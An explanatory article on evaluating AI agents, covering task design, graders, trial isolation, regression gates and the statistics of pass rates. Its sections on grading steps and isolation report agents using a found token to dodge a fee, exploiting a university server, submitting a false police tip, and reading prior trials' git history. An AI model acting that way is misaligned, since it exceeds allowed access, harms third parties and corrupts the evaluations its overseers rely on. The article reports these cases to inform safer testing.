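# Offline and online evaluation of AI agents: test sets, release gates, production sampling and LLM judges

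## What offline and online evaluation are

Offline and online evaluation are two ways of measuring how well an AI agent performs. An agent is a language model with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps, for example to search a database, send an email or edit a file. In offline evaluation, a team runs the agent on a stored set of test cases, without real users, usually before releasing a new version. In online evaluation, the team scores the agent's runs for real users. Software engineers have done something similar for decades, running a test suite before each release and monitoring the software afterwards. Both are harder with agents because the same request can lead to different steps on different days, an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow, and much of what an agent writes has no single correct version to compare it with.

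### One refund, from request to database

For example, a customer support agent at an online shop might have tools to look up orders, fetch the refund policy and issue refunds through the shop's payment system. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, but a human must handle any refund over $100. A customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived with one dead earpiece and asks for a refund. The agent asks for the order number and looks up the order, which shows that the headphones cost $64 and were delivered 12 days ago. It fetches the policy, concludes that the order qualifies, and calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount. The payment system adds a row to the refunds table in the shop's database. The agent then tells the customer, "Your refund is processed."

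A run is everything from the customer's first message to the agent's last. The trace is the full record of that run, including messages, tool calls, tool results, timings and errors. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, in this case whether the refunds table has a $64 refund for that order. A grader is whatever scores the run.

To test the agent on the same situation before a release, the team writes it down as a task, which is a test case with defined inputs (the customer's complaint, a test database containing the order) and success criteria (one refund of $64 and no other change). Each attempt at the task is a trial. Teams run several trials because a model's output varies between attempts. These definitions largely follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

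The agent's closing message is poor evidence that the customer got the money. The model generates the message from the conversation so far, and after a refund call it is likely to write "your refund is processed" whether or not the payment went through. The software doesn't check that sentence against the payment record. The customer could get the same message if the payment system timed out, or if the agent refunded a different order, called the tool twice and paid the customer twice, or never called it. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says "Your flight has been booked," which doesn't count as success unless a reservation exists in the database.

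A Microsoft project called ThinkingBox tested this by running 507 business workflows 20 times each. According to SnipVote's *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (2026), an AI-written digest, valid tool calls and plausible final answers did not prove that the agent had completed the task. The digest is weak evidence for any exact failure rate, though one would expect the general finding given how agents produce text.

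The gap between an agent's message and the actual outcome matters more as agents become able to change records. In May and June 2026, the software companies Notion and Vercel and the investment firm Amplify surveyed 1,053 people building with AI. Among those using agents, 90% let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier, and 25% let them do so with full autonomy.

### What a team can learn from each

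Offline and online evaluation differ in where the runs come from and when they are scored. In offline evaluation, the team sets up the runs and scores them before customers depend on the new version. In online evaluation, customers supply the requests, and scoring happens after the agent has acted. That scoring can be delayed. For example, a job that scores yesterday's refund conversations overnight is online evaluation because real customers took part in them.

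Offline evaluation gives the team control over the inputs and often a known right answer. The team put the headphones order in the test database, so it knows that a $64 refund is due. It can add an order delivered 45 days ago and know that the agent should refuse a refund. It can also give the old and new versions of the agent identical requests, or test a fraudster's request for a refund on someone else's order without paying anybody. However, the tests cover only situations that somebody thought to write down, and Anthropic warns of false confidence when they don't match real usage.

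The answer a test set treats as correct can also be wrong. On τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 solved a booking problem by using a loophole it found in an airline's policy. It failed the task as written, although Anthropic says its solution was better for the user.

Online evaluation uses real inputs, including ones nobody would have invented, such as a customer asking for a refund and an address change in one sentence, or pasting in an order number from another shop. These inputs usually come without right answers. The shop can check its database to see whether the refund row exists, but it has no independent verdict on whether the customer should have received $64. Anthropic says production monitoring provides "ground truth on how agents actually perform" and, in the same list, says it lacks ground truth for grading. Both can be true because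 real failures occur in production, but nobody has labeled them. By the time someone does, the customer has already experienced the problem.

This is why teams use both when they can. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing changes to the instructions given to language models, assigns known failures to offline evaluation, and new failures and shifts in what users ask for to online evaluation. Some checks work in either setting. Checking that no refund exceeds the price of the order doesn't require an expected answer, so the same code can score both test runs and live ones. If the live pass rate then drifts from the offline one, the team has a specific difference to investigate.

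### Code, LLM judges and people

Graders can be code, LLM judges or people. Code can compare the refunds table with the expected row in milliseconds and give the same result every time, but it may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge is a language model given scoring instructions. It can assess things that code cannot, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly, but it makes errors that the team has to measure. A person who knows the business can settle hard cases and provide the judgments used to calibrate the LLM judge, but paying people to review everything is too expensive.

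One task can use several graders. In an example from Anthropic, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is marked "resolved" and the refund "processed", that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was at most $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge assesses empathy, clarity and whether the agent based its reply on the policy it had fetched. The team running the evaluation can require every grader to pass, or require the weighted sum of the scores to reach a threshold. Using only a weighted score is risky for refunds, because a warm tone could offset a payment to the wrong person.

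### Capability tests and regression tests

Capability tests measure what the agent can do at the edge of its ability. Anthropic advises starting them at a low pass rate so that there is room to improve. For the refund agent, they might include orders that shipped in two parcels, gifts where the payer and the recipient differ, or a single item returned from a discounted bundle. Regression tests check that the agent still handles what it handled before, such as the plain refund on day 12, the refusal on day 45, and the hand-off to a human above $100. Nearly all of them should pass, so a low pass rate is a warning. Even a sensible edit can cause a regression, which means the agent gets worse at something it did before. For example, instructions to be more generous about damaged parcels may also lead the agent to approve a refund on day 45.

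Combining regression and capability tests into one score can hide regressions. Suppose a team has 50 of each, and the current version passes all 50 regression tests and 15 capability tests. A new version passes 45 and 20. Both versions score 65 out of 100, but the new one has broken five things that customers relied on. Once the agent reliably passes a capability test, that test can show little further improvement, and the team can keep it as a regression test.

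The parts form a cycle. A developer changes the agent's instructions, its tools or the underlying model. The team runs the new version on the test set, and a rule called a regression gate blocks the release if the offline results fall below a set standard. After release, the system records traces of real runs, and graders score a sample of them. When a sampled run fails, the team turns it into a new task, reproduces the failure, fixes it and keeps the task as a permanent regression test. Langfuse's *AI agent evaluation*, a guide from a maker of evaluation software, presents this as the standard loop.

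### How common these practices are

Many working agents have no such loop. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025, and concentrates on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the interviewed teams had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Of the other five, one built its test set from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from material such as logs, support tickets and existing test cases.

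Of the 31 respondents who answered the survey's question about graders, 23 (74%) used human reviewers, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used rules in code, with some using more than one. Even for a random sample of that size, the 95% interval around 74% would run from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence. The study's human category also includes experts who approve an agent's proposed action before it takes effect, and such approval is closer to supervision than to scoring.

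The study does not give separate figures for offline and online evaluation. The best available figures on that split come from *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for tracing and evaluating agents. The survey collected 1,340 responses in November and December 2025.

| Practice | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation on test sets | 52.4% | not given |
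| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |
| Some recording of what agents do | 89% | 94% |

LangChain's previous survey, *State of AI Agents*, reported 39.8% for offline evaluation and 32.5% for online evaluation. The newer offline figure is hard to reconcile with the 15 teams out of 20 that had no test set. Part of the difference is probably due to definitions, because a respondent can tick "offline evaluation" for a spreadsheet of prompts that would not count as tasks with expected outputs. People who answer a survey from an evaluation vendor may also be keener on evaluation than most. Far more teams record what their agents do than score any of it, as the table's last row shows, and that gap is harder to attribute to definitions or to who responded.

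Much of the remaining work is informal. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models and found practices ranging from "vibe checks", which means trying the product and judging by feel, to organised evaluation. Some teams collected scores but could not improve anything, because they could not tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the document retrieval or the model. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a talk on the survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel, reported that vibe review was still the most common method. Of 27 AI product companies surveyed for *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark drawn from production work, 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product.

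Some companies nevertheless rely on tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on an August survey by the news site VentureBeat of 140 self-selected readers and panel members. Of organisations that deployed autonomous agents, 32% already allowed certain low-risk production changes on automated results without human review, and another 24% were building towards it. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass internal tests and then fail customers within the past year. A company with one such failure in fifty releases counts the same as a company with ten, so the survey doesn't measure how often bad versions pass the tests.

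## Building an offline test set and its graders

According to Anthropic, a team can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from past failures. Good sources are the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks that developers already do by hand before a release. A small set is enough early on because a single edit to the agent's instructions often fixes or breaks a large share of requests, but many teams delay because they think they need hundreds of tasks. In a set of 30, each task is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a set that small will probably miss a fault that affects one customer in a hundred. A mature agent needs more tasks and harder ones because changes to it have smaller effects.

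For the online shop's refund agent, a month of complaints might include a customer who got two refunds for one order, another who got a refund on day 45, and a third who was told the money was on its way even though the payment system had timed out. Each complaint can become a task in the test set. Anthropic suggests starting with the failures that hurt users most.

### From a complaint to a task

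A good task is one on which two experts, working separately, would agree whether the agent passed. "Deal properly with a customer whose headphones are broken" is too vague, because one support manager may expect a refund and another a replacement. If the task specifies that the customer asks for a refund and that the policy grants one within 30 days, both managers should give the same verdict. If they still disagree, the shop's policy is probably unclear, and the team needs to clarify it before testing.

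The agent must also be able to find out everything the graders will check. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found a typical mistake in which a task tells the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look for the script in one particular place. Similarly, a grader should fail the refund agent for skipping an identity check only if the policy requires one.

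Each task should come with a reference solution, a worked answer that passes all the graders. For the headphones, a developer could write a short script that verifies the customer, refunds $64 and sends a suitable reply. If the script fails any grader, the fault lies in the task or the graders. Anthropic likewise treats a broken task as the most likely cause when a strong model fails every one of many trials. Running an agent that ought to fail, such as one that does nothing, is also useful. An early version of τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer service benchmark τ2-bench, counted empty responses as successes.

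The set also needs cases where the agent should hold back. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and others that the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind could have produced a model that searched for almost everything. Even with both kinds, the team had to revise the instructions and the tests many times to get the balance right.

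A single test can easily have this flaw. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a post on Google's developer blog, gives an example test that passes if the agent calls a search tool when someone asks about the weather in Mountain View. An agent that searches before every reply would also pass. For refunds, the cases where the agent shouldn't issue one itself include an order delivered 45 days ago, a $140 order that should go to a human, and a customer who only wants to know the refund policy. The do-nothing agent would pass all three if the graders only checked that no refund row exists, so they also have to check that the agent explained the refusal, handed over the case or answered the question.

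### One refund task in full

The headphones task could look like this:

```yaml
task: refund-headphones-day-12

customer (played by a second language model):
  opening message: "One side of my headphones is dead. Can I get a refund?"
  gives if asked: order number A-1042, email address on the order

policy the agent can fetch:
  - refunds allowed within 30 days of delivery
  - verify the customer's email address before any refund
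  - a human handles refunds over $100

starting state:
  today: 2026-03-13
  orders:
    - {id: A-1042, item: headphones, price: 64.00, delivered: 2026-03-01}
    - {id: A-1043, item: speaker, price: 89.00, delivered: 2026-03-01}
  refunds: none

graders:
  database check:
    - exactly one refund: {order: A-1042, amount: 64.00, status: processed}
    - orders and customer records unchanged
  tool-call check:
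    - verify_identity succeeds before the first call to issue_refund
  LLM judge (yes, no or unknown to each question):
    - Did the agent tell the customer that the refund is $64?
    - Does everything it said about the policy match the policy text?
    - Did it acknowledge that the product was faulty?

pass: both code checks pass and the judge answers yes three times
```

The task includes the speaker to catch an agent that picks the wrong order from the customer's account. It fixes today's date because otherwise the order would pass the 30-day limit within three weeks, and the right answer would change from a refund to a refusal. The second line of the database check catches damage elsewhere in the database. Descript, whose agent edits videos, tests whether the agent avoided breaking things separately from whether it did what the user asked.

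The judge's questions are narrow because vague ones, such as "Was the reply good?", don't set a standard and so produce inconsistent grades. Anthropic recommends scoring each dimension with a separate judge and letting a judge answer "unknown" instead of guessing when it lacks information.

The trial passes only if every grader passes it, but the team should store each grader's result separately. An agent that verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is closer to working than one that fails at the first step, yet the overall result for both is "fail".

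### Grading the outcome or the steps

The database check grades the outcome, and the tool-call check grades one of the steps. Anthropic advises against requiring an agent to follow an exact sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't foresee. A check might require the refund agent to look up the order, fetch the policy, verify the customer and issue the refund in exactly that sequence. But the agent might sensibly read the policy first, or find the order by email address when the customer has lost the number. The check would fail both trials even though the customer got the right refund.

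Outcome checks have the opposite weakness. If the agent refunds $64 without verifying who is asking, the database row looks the same as if it had checked. An agent that skips this step could also refund a thief who has someone else's order number.

Agents sometimes take forbidden routes to useful results. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several cases of Claude getting around restrictions to reach data. In one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. A state agency charged for access to its database, and Claude avoided the fee by using a token it had found in the agency's public dashboard. A grader that checked only the resulting statistics would have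 missed this.

Mullen and Gunderman argue for grading steps for a different reason, that it helps explain a score. A team that runs only large end-to-end benchmarks may see its total move by a few points without knowing why. A small test of one action, such as whether a coding agent runs the validator after changing a build file, points to the behaviour that changed. They recommend strict step checks for simple tasks with one best solution, and looser checks of the result for complex tasks, where an unexpected route may be correct.

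A step check should be able to fail a trial if skipping the step would be wrong even with a perfect outcome. This seems a more useful criterion than the complexity of the task. In the simple refund task, the order of the lookups doesn't matter, but the identity check does, however complicated the conversation becomes. The team can record other step checks for diagnosis without counting them towards the pass.

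An outcome check can also cover too little of the outcome. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of open-source projects to review code changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would not have accepted many of these changes into their projects. The sample covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects and 95 of its 500 problems.

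Building graders that capture a maintainer's full standard takes a lot of work. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task in the coding benchmark, which comes from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. A shop needs far less work to grade a $64 refund, because it wrote the policy and can check most of the result in its own database.

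### Keeping each trial in its own environment

Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. If the first trial of the headphones task leaves its refund row behind, a careful agent in the second trial will see that the order already has a refund and won't issue another. It never calls the refund tool, so it fails the tool-call check even though it acted correctly. A careless agent issues a second refund and fails the database check. An agent that does nothing passes the database check because the row from the first trial is still there.

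Leftovers from earlier trials can raise scores in less obvious ways. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of past code changes) from previous trials. A public project's git history can also contain the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how that research group runs the benchmark, therefore specifies that each test environment has no network access and no git history from after the date of the original bug report. Otherwise, an agent could look up the human fix.

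Trials that share a machine can also fail together. If the machine runs out of memory, ten trials may fail for one reason unrelated to the agent, and a team that counts them as ten separate failures will think it has far more evidence than it does.

Isolation also protects people outside the company. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The instructions had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but by Anthropic's account they "did not rule out form submissions."

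Claude submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28. The Philadelphia police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The disclosure covered internal use as well as tests, and some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them.

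The false tip shows why a list of banned actions is a weak safeguard: someone has to think of each action in advance, and nobody had thought of tip forms. The list matters much less if the test environment can't reach the internet. The refund agent's tests should likewise use a copy of the payment system that can't move money and a mail server that doesn't deliver messages.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours it disclosed to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. In another of the cases, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university-hosted tool it needed for an analysis, and exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. If persistence is the cause, an impossible task is especially risky when the agent has live internet access, and using a reference solution to prove beforehand that the task is solvable removes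 one reason for the agent to look for a workaround.

An offline copy of a website is less realistic than the live site, which is a drawback for testing agents that browse, but it stays the same over time. Live sites add features such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block bots, so a task that was easy in spring may be much harder by autumn.

### When the test is wrong

A faulty test can make a good agent look poor. CORE-Bench measures whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise mainly to fixing grading bugs, such as a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's team, separates the causes and shows that most of the rise did not come from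 grading fixes.

The team had first run the model in CORE-Agent, a standard scaffold it had built to compare many models in the same way. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools and runs its steps. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the benchmark then raised it to 95%. The team accepted valid answers that the grader had marked wrong on eight tasks, and dropped one task because its dataset had disappeared from the web.

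| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

The scaffold changed the ranking as well as the scores. Opus 4.1 was the best of the four in CORE-Agent and the worst in Claude Code. The team didn't know why, but suggested that the newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions which helped weaker models hindered stronger ones. A company that tests a new model only in its old scaffold could therefore reject one that would work better in a different scaffold.

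OpenAI's guidance on third-party evaluations recommends testing what a system can do by giving it the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably use. For controlled comparisons of two systems, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using a shared scaffold or a set of scaffolds chosen in advance. A company deciding what to release has to test the whole agent, including its scaffold, as customers will use it.

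Some grading errors favour the worse agent. Anthropic reports an example from METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR found that the instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it. Anthropic says this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. It is easy to make the same mistake when grading refunds. If the policy is to send refunds "over $100" to a human, but the grader's code applies that rule to refunds of "$100 or more", an agent that correctly refunds exactly $100 will fail.

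Careful review at the start doesn't find all such faults. The CORE-Bench team had checked each paper's results by hand and run every task three times. But the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new, so few trials got far enough to expose the grader's faults. These appeared when stronger agents began solving tasks in unexpected ways. Someone therefore has to keep reading traces as the agent improves, especially for tasks it keeps failing.

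If a team reads only the failures, its corrections will bias the score upward, because it can find good answers that the grader rejected but not bad answers that the grader accepted. The team should read some of the passes too.

Fixing a grader also means that old scores can't be compared with new ones. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch gave the setup a new version number, retested key models and left the older results out of its main chart. A company can do the same on a small scale by running its current agent on the corrected tests before judging a new agent.

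These details matter most when a score supports a safety decision. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

### How a test set wears out

SWE-bench Verified shows that a carefully made test set can lose its value. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. OpenAI helped create the set in 2024, and three software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

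The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting it. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never named, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of the audited problems, the tests covered features that the description never mentioned.

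The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. Even if the other 362 problems have no faults, about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Most of the apparent room for improvement was therefore in problems with faulty tests.

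Models could pass some of those tests anyway because the answers were in their training data. The projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns per problem. Each model could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the problem description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A better score on problems like that may only reflect how much of the project's history the model has memorized.

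OpenAI switched to reporting results on SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of leakage. It recommends that anyone who publishes a test set protect it with a password and add canary strings, unique markers that let AI developers find the files and remove them from training data.

A shop's refund tasks are much less likely to end up in a model's training data, as long as nobody posts them online, but they can still leak into the agent's instructions. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that nothing else has broken. This can be an efficient way to fix a fault, but after twenty rewrites aimed at the headphones task, a pass on that task is little evidence that the agent can handle a broken kettle. A team can guard against this by keeping some tasks out of the loop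 and running them only occasionally. The CORE-Bench team had held back a second set of papers to use once agents passed 80% on the original one.

Even a sound test set with no leaks can show little further improvement once agents pass nearly all of it, so the team may overlook a better model. Qodo, which makes code review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because it had tested the model on short coding problems with one attempt at each, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex work. The improvement became visible when Qodo built a new set of agent tasks.

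## How a regression gate decides whether to block a release

A regression gate needs a trigger, a set of tasks, a number of trials for each task, a rule for deciding from the results whether to block the release, and somebody with the authority to overrule that decision.

A gate can be a short script, like the one in Anthropic's training material for companies that use Claude Code. It runs whenever a developer proposes a change to the agent's instructions or tests, and every night at 2 a.m. For each task, the script restores an old copy of the code, adds the new instructions, removes the tests so that the agent can't read them, lets the agent make one attempt and runs the checks. If any task fails, the whole suite fails, and the developer can't merge the change without a review.

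In Anthropic's example, a developer at an insurer shortens the agent's instructions and drops a line against logging the contents of responses, because other safeguards seem to cover it. The agent then writes a customer's name and phone number to a log, one of five checks fails, and the line goes back in. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a similar case in which an edit removed a policy reminder and violations rose from zero to 0.12 in the gate's tests. The remedy was to revert the edit.

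### Triggers, tasks and overrides

Any change to the instructions, model, tools, code or default settings should trigger the gate. The nightly run is for changes made outside the company. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday because the provider updated the model without notice. A gate can't block an update that has already happened, but a nightly run can reveal it before complaints arrive.

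Running every task on every change may take too long. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data analysis agent at Meta whose 519 test questions take about three hours to run. The team now lets developers run fixed subsets of 100 to 400 questions that cover the range of difficulty. With 200 questions, the estimated pass rate differed from the full result by 1.4 percentage points on average, which could hide a small regression. She and Lin haven't yet measured how many regressions the subsets miss, and they recommend running the full set periodically.

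A regression gate can hold a build as well as release or reject it. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant that uses "hold" to send narrow failures to the engineers. The gate sets a minimum for each of several measures, such as 80% for task success and 95% for safety, and rejects a build outright if any measure falls below 70% of its minimum. In 38 runs, it rejected two builds. Both had failed to cite sources, and the gate would have released them if it had not measured citations separately.

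Fixed minimums like these catch only large drops in the success rate. The assistant normally succeeded on 92–95% of tasks, so a build could lose 12 points and still clear the 80% minimum. To catch a smaller regression, the gate has to compare the new version with the old one, and chance affects both results.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe how an agent does over several trials at the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, with three independent trials:

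```
pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ = 98%
pass^3 = 0.75³     = 42%
```

Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough, as when a programmer can choose among several proposed fixes, and pass^k where customers expect the agent to work every time, as they would with a refund agent. Using pass@3 in a refund agent's gate would hide serious faults. If the agent's success rate on the headphones task fell from 99% to 50%, at least one of three trials would still succeed 87.5% of the time.

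A team doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate both measures from m trials with c successes. The standard formulas count the possible groups of k trials, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
```

With seven successes in ten trials, pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. Simply cubing 70% gives 34%, which is too high on average.

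The team should calculate each measure separately for each task and then average the results, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 34.4% of problems on an average run. If it had the same chance of solving every problem, its pass^5, the probability of solving a problem in all five of five attempts, would be only 0.5%. The measured pass^5 was 15.5%, so the agent solved some problems reliably and others hardly ever.

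### Why an unchanged agent can fail the gate

Suppose a test set has 100 tasks and the agent passes each one 99% of the time. The chance that it passes all of them in one run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A gate that requires every task to pass would block this agent 63% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 20 tasks it would block 18% of the time, and with 50 tasks 39%. Anthropic's example script requires every task to pass, although the training material allows a lower threshold for a suite of 20 to 50 tasks.

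Many agents give inconsistent results when the same test is repeated. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. When a gate's result varies like this, developers soon learn to rerun it until it passes, which in effect replaces the gate's rule with pass@k.

A gate that blocks any release whose total score falls is little better, because an unchanged agent will score lower than last time in nearly half of all comparisons. Across the 12 setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation remained and grew. In one pair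 of runs, the text was identical for 93 tokens (the word fragments that models produce). Then one run searched a single file and the other searched the whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

*TAME* (2026) tested what happens when a program repeatedly edits an agent's instructions and keeps every edit that raises the score on a small sample. Of the edits it kept, 45% brought no gain on separate test data. In seven of ten runs, the program at some point deployed instructions that scored more than two points worse than an earlier version. Requiring the gain to exceed one standard error, a measure of the chance variation in a result, prevented drops of that size and produced about the same total gain. Requiring two standard errors was too strict, because the final result was two points lower and the program accepted no edits in two of the ten runs.

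### How many trials a comparison needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied the standard statistics of experiments to language model tests, and later work on regression gates builds on the same methods. If an agent passes a share p of n independent trials, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). To get the standard error of the difference between two versions tested separately, the team squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root.

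With 50 trials per version and a pass rate of about 90%, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points. A 95% interval therefore extends about 12 points either way, so two identical versions can score 10 points apart by chance. If the new version's true pass rate is 3 points lower, a test of this size will detect the drop only about 7% of the time.

To find the number of trials needed, the team chooses the fall it wants to detect, the acceptable rate of false alarms and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 90% to 87%, with 5% false alarms in a two-sided test and 80% power:

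```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03²
  = 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009
  ≈ 1,770 independent trials per version
```

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. A one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, needs about 1,400. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a small regression takes a very large sample.

| Pass rate before and after | Trials needed per version |
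|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 90% to 87% | about 1,770 |
| 90% to 89% | about 14,750 |
| 99% to 96% | about 420 |

The last row shows a practical advantage of keeping regression tests separate from capability tests. When an agent passes nearly everything, its results vary less, so a 3-point fall stands out sooner.

The cost can still be prohibitive. Bhardwaj calculates that running a complex agent through 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check. Simple refund conversations cost far less, but few teams would run 1,770 of them for each edit.

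### Comparing the versions task by task

The easiest improvement is to give both versions the same tasks and compare them task by task. Some tasks are hard for both versions, and pairing the results removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If the old and new results have a correlation of 0.5, the example needs about 890 trials instead of 1,770. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of 84 game programming tasks with 16 attempts at each, pairing cut the smallest reliably detectable difference from 18.3 points to 9.2.

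When each version tries each task once, only the tasks where their results differ matter to the comparison. For example, if both versions pass 84 of 100 refund tasks, both fail 4, the old version alone passes 9 and the new version alone passes 3, the score falls from 93 to 87. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one. Nine or more would go against the new version 7.3% of the time, so even this 6-point fall could be due to chance. This calculation is a one-sided exact McNemar test.

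In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used the test at Amazon to check whether making a model cheaper to run had made it worse. With more than 20,000 questions, they could detect a fall of 0.3 points. By contrast, *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a paired test on only 60 tasks would detect a true 5-point improvement just 8% of the time, and that 80% power would require 157 tasks. The same calculation applies to a fall.

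*AgentDevel* (2026) sensibly recommends that the gate include a close review of each task that goes from pass to fail, but the number of such tasks is a poor basis for blocking a release. When Kübler and colleagues reran a model without any intended change in quality, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers still switched between right and wrong, and agents' results switch more often. It is better to rerun those tasks several times on both versions and judge them only by the new trials. The first results are biased because the team selected the tasks for going from pass to fail.

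Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by dropping questions whose result never changes. That works for their purpose because compressing a model does slight damage everywhere. It seems risky for an agent, because a careless edit to the instructions could make the refund agent fail a task it has always passed, such as refusing a refund on day 45.

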